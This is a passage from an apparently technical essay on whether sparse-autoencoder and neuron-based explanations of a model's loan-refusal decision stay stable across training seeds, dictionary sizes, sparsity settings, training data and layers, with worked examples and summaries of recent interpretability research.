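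The applicant needs a letter that mentions the postcode. It could explain that the missed payment and the postcode both counted against the application, and that the application would have been approved without the missed payment, or with both a different postcode and longer employment. The applicant could then ask for a correction if the record of the missed payment is wrong.

The postcode is probably correct, so the applicant would have to challenge its use. As Górski notes, the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. The applicant could argue that the district someone lives in is not one of those circumstances, and the lender could reply that it helps predict repayment. A court can settle that dispute only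 if the applicant knows that the postcode affected the decision.

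## Do separate training runs find the same features?

The lender can mention the postcode in its letter only because its dictionary contains a "postcode area" feature. If the lender retrained the SAE with a different seed, the new dictionary might have no such feature, and the applicant would get a different letter about the same decision. How likely this is depends on how many of the dictionary's features reappear across training runs.

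### How to compare two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no natural order. Shuffling them leaves the SAE's output unchanged, so feature 12 in one run has no special connection to feature 12 in another. A comparison therefore starts by finding each feature's closest counterpart, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a similarity of about 0.035 on average, ignoring the sign. Researchers commonly count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, but it allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between the features.

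Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run can give two features the same counterpart. Suppose "missed payment" has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with the other run's features X and Y, and "late payment" has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. Both are closest to X. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs "missed payment" with Y and "late payment" with X, for a total of 1.6 rather than 1.2. In practice the choice matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both methods and got sets of matched features that overlapped by about 98%.

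### How much of a dictionary comes back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. By their strict definition, a feature was shared only if its encoder template and its decoder direction both matched the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. In one with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

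Many of the features without a counterpart were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to word fragments. A single run can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the SAE's loss, which mean that different starting weights can lead to different solutions. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

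Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this is too pessimistic. They argue that researchers should aim for consistency between runs and report it for every SAE, using the average absolute cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across runs. Consistent features would let others repeat a finding and reuse labels. They would also give outsiders, such as an auditor who can't see a lender's files, more reason to trust explanations from an SAE trained on private data. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability.

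Their best TopK SAE for Pythia-160M scored 0.82. We can't compare this directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because an average of 0.82 could mean that 82% of features were identical in both runs and the rest had no counterpart, or that every feature's direction differed by 35 degrees. A language model rated the labels of matched features as much closer when the features' directions were similar. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, averaged 8.3 out of 10, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

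There is also a direct contradiction about which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. Later results point both ways:

| Source and model | Measure | TopK | ReLU with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | Average similarity | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Average similarity | 0.79 | 0.57 |
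| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Features that return in at least 95% of runs | 52% | 81% |

Part of the explanation may be that many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE were almost never active, which lowered its average. They also chose the settings that gave each type its highest consistency, whereas the GPT-2 row compares SAEs with about the same number of active features. The stable ReLU SAE in that row explained less of the variance, 83% against 89%. We can't safely conclude that either type is more stable in general.

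Results vary widely even among TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of the same small model, Pythia-70M. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of features had a counterpart in both of two other runs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found a close counterpart for fewer than 10% of features with ordinary training. The amount of training may account for some of the gap. Among features that Lim and colleagues could clearly class as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. A lender therefore can't assume that a published figure applies to its own dictionary.

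Published figures for the overlap between runs may also be higher than an auditor would find. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data fixed, which probably makes features from different runs easier to match. An auditor who trained a separate SAE would be unlikely to use the lender's order. Comparisons between public dictionaries can mislead for a similar reason. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed.

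### What the stable and unstable features do

A low share of returning features would matter less if the missing ones hardly affected the model. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They defined a feature's stability as the probability that it reappears in a new run. For each feature in one run, they estimated this as the share of the other 95 runs that contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. Average stability was about 0.75. Roughly half the features were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of runs, and up to a tenth were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

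The researchers then removed features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these are active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable features. At those rates, four unstable features are active more often than one stable feature, so the comparison if anything overstates the importance of the unstable ones.

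The labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar phrases. This difference is encouraging for an auditor, because a reason such as "missed payment" is more like the stable kind. But the removal test averages over ordinary web text, and a feature that hardly matters there could still determine the outcome of one unusual application.

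Unstable features rarely recur individually, but together they occupy much the same part of activation space in each run, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this using synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. New runs nearly always recovered the 80, but they recovered features in the plane only about a quarter of the time, because each run found the plane but divided it up differently.

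In GPT-2 the shared region is much less compact. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. We can infer little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies in a region that large. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

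Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from six simple statistics of a single run, which could spare an auditor from training dozens of SAEs. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their predictor ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most informative statistic was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with close neighbours reappeared across runs more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

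In a crowded region, a feature might seem to return just because another direction is nearby. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when matched features were active. The correlation was typically 0.90 for the best match and almost zero for the second-best, so the matches were probably real. The predictor worked on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics. It also can't show whether matched features have the same effect on the output.

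A stable feature isn't necessarily a clear one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines the transcoders that researchers use to build attribution graphs. In most of its settings for Gemma 3 4B, more than half of the features shared between seeds were copies of single neurons. Such a feature would return in every run because the neuron is always there, but the neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability does at least distinguish a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. Label scores often fail to do this.

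### When there is only one way to split an activation

Good training runs need not agree, because an activation can sometimes be split into features in more than one way. For example, with feature directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.8, 0.6) and D = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.4, 1.4) equals both 1.4A + 1.4B and C + D. Both versions use two features and leave no error, so the training objective of a TopK SAE limited to two features doesn't favor either. If the four features had different labels, the reasons given to the applicant would depend on which pair the encoder used.

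The example is a small case of a construction in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026). The paper proves that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. Two runs could therefore learn exactly the same dictionary and still give different explanations.

By a classical result, no activation can be split in two different ways using at most k features each if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals zero with weights that aren't all zero. If an activation had two such splits, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of this kind with at most 2k directions, so the spark would be at most 2k. In the example k is 2, so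 the spark would have to be greater than 4, but it is at most 3 because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

This determines the feature strengths once the dictionary is fixed. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that covers the dictionary itself. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, using k features at a time, they must be identical except for the order and scale of their features. Neither difference would matter to an auditor, since rescaling a feature changes its strength and its effect per unit in ways that cancel out, leaving its contribution the same.

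Trained SAEs fall well short of these conditions. Their reconstructions are never exact. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness for a set of k × C(m, k)² examples, where m is the number of features and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For Song and colleagues' SAE, with 16,384 features and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples, and they trained on 500 million tokens. (A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it.)

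Checking the spark of a large dictionary is computationally infeasible, so researchers often look at coherence, the highest similarity between any two of its features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the classical guarantees need low coherence but that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models. Related concepts such as "missed payment" and "late payment" are likely to have similar directions.

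Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker result that suits real data better. Two runs will nearly agree if the reconstruction error is small and if the features active on any two inputs, taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions. The data must also be varied enough that, for example, no two features always occur together. They think ordinary SAEs miss these conditions in several ways. Feature strengths can't be negative, so a dictionary often uses two features for one concept and its opposite. The encoder compares the activation with each template in a single step, which may be too simple to find the best combination of features.

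They also compared two TopK runs on Pythia-160M whose dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' score. When both SAEs processed the same activation, with 40 active features each, the matched active features made up only 40% of all those active in either run. This means about 23 of each SAE's 40 active features had an active counterpart in the other, and about 17 did not.

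### Ways to make runs agree

Allowing negative strengths raised that overlap to 63%, or about 31 features out of 40. Nelson and colleagues also tried a more powerful encoder that refines its answer in five steps. On synthetic data with random feature directions, it made the runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M it had the lowest reconstruction error of any version, but the overlap fell to 38%, slightly below that of an ordinary TopK SAE. An improvement that works on synthetic data may therefore not help with a real model. A lender also can't use a low reconstruction error as a sign of stable explanations.

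Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

penalty = λ (‖W_e‖² + ‖W_d‖²)

W_e and W_d are the encoder and decoder weights. Because every decoder direction was kept at length 1, the penalty in effect acted only on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that passed the strict matching test across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. It also raised the success rate of steering from 6.3% to 13.0% among features that a language model could label validly.

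The improvement is smaller than it looks, because about 90% of the features died. In the SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, 16,384 features were live without the penalty and 1,699 with it. By those counts, the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They sampled 300 of the surviving features, and 115 got no valid label. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

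*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains features in a fixed order of importance, so that the early ones have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the later ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the leading features were more stable across training runs than those in Matryoshka SAEs. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of the 4,096 features, and average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than in Matryoshka SAEs.

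Developers can also fine-tune the language model itself so that its activations have a unique decomposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. A lender could do this before deploying a model. It wouldn't help an applicant already refused under the original model, because the explanation would be about the fine-tuned model.

The most practical method may be to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that had reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and scored slightly better on labels and probing, though slightly worse on two tests of removing a concept. But rare features tend to be the least stable. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, matched features had an average similarity of 0.96 among the most often active and 0.51 among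 the rarest. A lender that kept only the reproducible features might discard the one that explains a decision on an unusual application.

### An explanation that names five features

Suppose a letter gives five features as reasons. If each feature reappears independently with probability 0.3, all five return in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of retrainings. If the probability is 0.9, all five return in 0.9⁵, or 59%. Because this calculation assumes independence, it may not give a letter's reliability when applied to the share of features that two dictionaries have in common.

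Neither figure applies directly, because features differ greatly in how stable they are. If 30% of a dictionary's features always return and the rest never do, the average stability is 0.3. But a letter that names five features will stay the same after every retraining if all five are stable, and will always change otherwise. The lender also picked the five features for their large contributions, not at random, and the removal test on GPT-2 suggests that influential features are more stable than average.

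The calculation is also too optimistic because a feature can return to the dictionary without returning to the explanation. In the loan example, "postcode area" contributes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Suppose a second run finds two different features in the same plane, each at 45 degrees to the original. Both have a similarity of 0.707 with "postcode area", so it counts as having returned. But each new feature has a strength of 1.06 and an effect of 0.57, so it contributes only 0.6. The total is still 1.2, but neither feature reaches the lender's threshold of 1.0, so the letter no longer mentions the postcode.

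Li found something similar when comparing attribution graphs between seeds. The comparison scored how well one run's graph could be rebuilt from the other's, where 1 is perfect. Matching features one to one scored 0.22, while writing each feature as a mixture of several features from the other run scored 0.57. For the features that one run had selected for its graph, the mixtures scored 0.85, but only 0.47 when the other graph kept only its own selected features. Much of the information was present in both runs, but cutting each graph down to a readable size lost a good part of it. These graphs link features across layers in small models, so the numbers don't carry over to a short list of reasons for one automated score.

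An auditor should therefore measure the stability of the features that carry the attribution, on the file in question. The lender would keep the model and the application fixed, train perhaps 20 SAEs with different seeds and data orders, and produce a full explanation with each. For every reason i in the original letter, let r_i be the share of new explanations that contain a matching feature above the reporting threshold. With a_i for the original contributions, all positive here, a summary for the whole letter is

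R = (a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2 + …) / (a_1 + a_2 + …)

Suppose "missed payment" contributes 2.0 and reappears in 95% of the new explanations, while "postcode area" contributes 1.2 and reappears in 40%. R is then (1.90 + 0.48) / 3.2, or 0.74. That seems fairly high, but "postcode area", the reason the applicant is most likely to challenge, is missing from most of the new explanations, so the auditor should report each r_i as well. It would also help to add up the contributions of all address-related features. If the total stays near 1.2 while the individual features change, the lender can defend a broader reason, such as "where you live", that no single feature supports.

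Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often a reason appears. A reason found in all 20 could still have a true rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A reason found in only a few may still be correct, since a single run sometimes picks up a real pattern that others miss, as the run with the Supreme Court citations did. To support such a reason, the lender would need evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary, such as the result of changing the address on the application.

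## How much do training choices change the explanation?

A dictionary depends on the random seed and on choices the lender's engineers make before training. They decide how many features the SAE will have, how many can be active at once, which type of SAE to use, which texts to train it on and which layer of the model to read. These choices don't change the model or its decisions, but each can change the reasons in a letter.

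### Dictionary size

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues described it after training dictionaries of different sizes on the same 512 neurons. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to the letters in such strings, another to the digits, and another to strings that encode ordinary text.

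Features for place names can also split as dictionaries get larger. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million.

A lender's "postcode area" feature could easily split in the same way. Suppose the lender trains a larger dictionary, and the feature's contribution of 1.2 becomes 0.7 for "inner-city postcode" and 0.5 for "postcode near the docks". Neither reaches the reporting threshold of 1.0, so the letter now gives "missed payment" as the only reason. The model still refuses the loan with a score of 4.4, and the postcode still adds 1.2 to that score. A lender that wanted to keep postcodes out of its letters could choose the larger dictionary for that reason and defend it as more accurate. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would bring both features back, but an even larger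 dictionary could split them into contributions below 0.5.

A small dictionary tends to leave out rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for concepts such as chemical elements and cities. They found that a dictionary was more likely than not to have one only if the concept's share of the training text was above roughly 1/N, where N is the number of features that are ever active. N was about 12 million for their largest dictionary. A lender's dictionary of 16,000 features would be unlikely to include one for frozen foreign bank accounts.

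Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any size of SAE gives a complete list of features that don't break down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the inserted features improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others duplicated what was already there and helped only when they replaced existing features.

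"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a second SAE trained on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary to test whether the features break down further. The second SAE had 2,304 components, used about four for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. It broke down an "Einstein" feature, for example, into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The unexplained 45% is large, and nothing shows that "famous person" is a more basic unit than "Einstein". Still, the result makes it hard to argue that bigger dictionaries eventually reach the model's own basic units.

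Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task. For a refusal letter, a suitable size would give features about as broad as the entries an applicant can check or challenge, such as "postcode". This choice is a judgement about what applicants need, which reconstruction error does not measure.

### When a specific feature silences a general one

Splitting can also leave gaps in a general feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* by studying words' first letters, which are easy to check. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction partly encoded that the word begins with S. The researchers call this absorption. They confirmed it in hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the dictionary size or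 sparsity wouldn't eliminate it.

The training objective rewards absorption whenever a specific property always comes with a general one. If the general property points along (1, 0) and the specific one along (0, 1), an input with both has the activation (1, 1). With one feature for each property, both are active at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty applies to a total of 2. The SAE can instead point the specific feature along (0.71, 0.71), activate it at strength 1.41 and leave the general feature inactive. This gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty. In a TopK SAE, it also lets another feature be active in place of the general one.

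Suppose a "missed mortgage payment" feature absorbs "missed payment" in this way. The letter to someone who missed a mortgage payment may even improve, because its reason is more specific. But absorption can harm an audit of many files. If an auditor searches all refusals for contributions from "postcode area", that feature may not activate for districts that appear often enough to have their own features, so the search would miss the districts with the most applicants.

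### Sparsity and the type of SAE

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained with the wrong sparsity can mix features together. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made synthetic inputs with an average of 11 true features each. An SAE with about 11 active features recovered the true features. With far fewer, it blended features that tend to occur together, because a blend reconstructs more of the input when few features can be active. With far more, it also mixed features.

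A mixed feature can lead to a false reason in an applicant's letter. Suppose most applicants from one district rent their homes, and the SAE has learned a single feature halfway between the two properties. If "postcode" points along (1, 0) and "renting" along (0, 1), the mixed feature points along (0.71, 0.71). The model's score rises by 1 for each unit of "renting" and ignores the postcode. An applicant who lives in the district but owns a home has the activation (2, 0), so neither property adds anything to the score. But the mixed feature is active at 1.41 and has an effect of 0.71 per unit, so it contributes 1.0, which is enough for the letter to list it as a reason. The reconstruction error contributes −1.0 and cancels this out, but the letter doesn't mention the error.

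Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features. The obvious remedy is to allow more, but in TopK SAEs this has a cost. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, the number of features that TopK keeps, using three seeds for each combination. In their rewording test, rare features, meaning those active on 0.5–5% of inputs, stayed active this often:

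| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 features | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

Dictionary size hardly mattered, but raising k made rare features much less reliable. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so an engineer who looked only at reconstruction error would choose the setting that is worst for applicants with unusual circumstances.

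The cause seems to be that more features have nearly equal scores around the cutoff when k, the number of features kept, is larger. As k rose from 32 to 128, the share of texts on which the last feature kept and the first one dropped had almost equal scores rose from 10% to 54%. After rewording, the features closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%. In one example, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning moved a feature from rank 128, the last rank kept, to rank 155.

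This matters for the loan because a weakly active feature such as "postcode area" can still be one of the main reasons for the decision. If another applicant from the same district phrased an application differently, the feature might be inactive and the explanation would omit that reason. Two details limit how far the percentages apply to this case. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before measuring, whereas an attribution usually works token by token. Some rare features respond to the wording itself, so they should go inactive when it changes.

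Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the SAE to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is reworded. On new texts, this raised the reliability of rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%. It rose by only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

Other types of SAE use different rules to select active features. In a TopK SAE, a long personal statement can activate so many other features that "postcode area" no longer ranks among the top k. That can't happen directly in a JumpReLU SAE, where each feature has its own threshold, or in a BatchTopK SAE, which uses a fixed threshold after training. The same activation can therefore produce a postcode reason with one type of SAE but not another, even if both dictionaries contain the same direction. Huang and colleagues studied only TopK, so their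 results don't show that the alternatives are more reliable.

### Training data and layer

An SAE uses its limited number of features to represent whatever is common in its training text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined the direction in a small chat model that separates harmful requests, which the model refuses, from harmless ones. An SAE trained on conversations could reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features. One trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code, did much worse. Someone using the Pile SAE to explain a refusal could miss the most important part of the explanation, even though the language model was the same.

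A lender would probably do better to train its dictionary on loan applications than on web text. But a dictionary trained only on applications is likely to split postcode information more finely, across more features, because every application contains a postcode. Past applications also under-represent the kinds of people who rarely applied.

The choice of layer determines which stage of the model's computation the explanation describes. Early layers tend to have features for particular words, and later ones for broader ideas or for the words the model is about to write. Suppose that at an early layer "missed payment" contributes 2.0 to a refusal and "postcode area" contributes 1.2, and that the model later combines them into a feature an analyst would label "high-risk applicant", which contributes 3.2. A letter based on the later layer would be accurate but almost useless to the applicant,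 because "high risk" only restates the refusal. The lender also can't add the contributions from the two layers, because that would count the same influence twice.

An early layer is easier to connect to the application, but Marks and colleagues found that the simple attribution formula gives estimates that are too low in the earliest layers. A sensible compromise would be to use old applications to choose the latest layer at which entries in the file still have separate features, before looking at the disputed application.

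### Keeping a reason when its feature splits

The simplest remedy for splitting is to add up related features before applying the threshold. The two postcode features then count as one reason worth 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, and the letter mentions the postcode again. Bricken and colleagues found that features produced by splitting tend to point in similar directions, which helps identify them. But grouping can also create reasons. Twenty loosely related features worth 0.05 each add up to 1.0, and an analyst who leaves out negative contributions can make almost any group look important. The lender should therefore choose its groups before opening the applicant's file and count every member, positive or negative.

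Matryoshka SAEs build broad features into the training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and add up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

loss = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_r‖²

Here ĥ₁ uses only the features in the smallest dictionary, ĥ₂ uses those in the next one, and so on up to the full set. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without narrow features, so a general "postcode area" feature can't stay inactive whenever a narrower one is available. On Gemma-2-2B, this reduced absorption and improved results on probing and removing chosen concepts, but made reconstruction slightly worse.

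*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features merges those that tend to occur together, and that the problem is worse in smaller dictionaries. Because its inner dictionaries are small, a nested SAE could keep "postcode area" active in every district but mix it with renting. It could also divide the contribution between levels, with 0.8 for the general feature and 0.4 for the narrow one, and the reason would again miss the threshold. Features therefore still need to be grouped when the SAE is nested.

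A lender could also report results from several dictionaries. If all address features together contribute 1.2 with 16,000 features, 1.2 with 65,000 and 1.1 with 260,000, the reason "where you live" doesn't depend on which of these sizes the lender chose. If the totals were 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the lender would have only a hypothesis to test. The same comparison works for different values of k, SAE types and training texts, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the dictionaries share an assumption, such as that each feature is a single direction.

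### Explaining outputs in neurons

Some researchers now propose explaining outputs using the model's own neurons instead of a trained dictionary. The applicant's explanation would then not depend on a dictionary's size or random seed, and it would have no SAE reconstruction error. Early evidence that individual neurons respond to unrelated things had discouraged most researchers from this approach.

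Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs were unfair to neurons because they used the output of an MLP layer, where a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons' values before this mixing, they needed about a hundredth as many components to account for the same behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAEs. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed at their values on the given input, and needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients, the usual method.

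Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to perform the verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used. The model kept nearly all of its performance when they replaced the values of all the other neurons with averages, and lost nearly all of it when they replaced the values of those 200 instead. They then repeated the Dallas experiment. They found 257 neurons with high attributions, selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer as expected. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

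Finding the same steps in a different model, with different units, is good evidence that the steps aren't an artefact of one dictionary. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers hadn't known the six groups before they chose 23 neurons out of 257.

Basing a refusal letter on neurons makes the threshold problem worse. If 200 neurons share the 4.4 points equally, each contributes 0.022, which is too little to count as a reason, so the letter has none. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily and that the field needs principled ways to group them. Using neurons avoids the choices made in training a dictionary, but the explanation then depends mostly on how the neurons are grouped.

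#### Goodfire's claims and the objections

The case for neurons became much better known in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence against them. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of that evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

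Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. He also found that neurons in smaller image models cover broader concepts, such as all cars, while those in larger models cover particular kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, except that the level of detail depends on the size of the decision-making model rather than on an engineer's choice of dictionary.

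In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

The most detailed objection is in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which points out that this figure comes from a single model. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested needed 12% of its active neurons when the count included an always-on expert that Goodfire had left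 untouched.

Preserving the model's predictions in general takes 286,000 neurons, too many for anyone to read as reasons. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because they were explaining the choice between two verb forms. A loan score is also a single output, so 200 is the better comparison, although weighing a whole application probably involves more neurons than choosing between "do" and "does".

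Other critics doubt that readable neurons are enough to understand a model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that approximating what each neuron does is different from understanding how the whole network works, according to 商傳媒's *前OpenAI研究員發文震動AI界 主張神經網路可解釋性* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. These objections matter less to an applicant, who needs to understand one decision, than to someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe.

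Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give more direct evidence about single outputs. They studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about password cracking and about the Gospels. It adds the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron with several uses may therefore have only one in a given applicant's file, though its label must describe that use. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make the choice of layer matter less.

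In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The texts researchers use also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recommends tests on harder material, including nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A lender could run a version of this test on a few hundred of its past applications. It would keep only the neurons named in each explanation, set the rest to their average values, and count how many of the original decisions the model still makes.

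## Did the named features cause this output?

A lender that gives "postcode area" as a reason for refusing a loan could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the feature was active while the model processed the application. A stronger claim is that the feature contributed, meaning it changed the score. The strongest is that the feature was decisive, meaning the model would have approved the loan without it.

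### Active, contributing or decisive

Write s(h) for the score that the model computes from the activation h. Removing feature i, which has strength z_i and direction d_i, changes the score to s(h − z_i d_i). With a limit of 3.0, the claims become:

- Active: z_i > 0.
- Contributed: s(h − z_i d_i) is different from s(h).
- Decisive: s(h) is above 3.0, and s(h − z_i d_i) is not.

In the loan example, "missed payment" was decisive, because removing it lowers the score from 4.4 to 2.4, which reverses the refusal. "Postcode area" contributed but was not decisive, because removing it lowers the score only to 3.2 and the loan is still refused.

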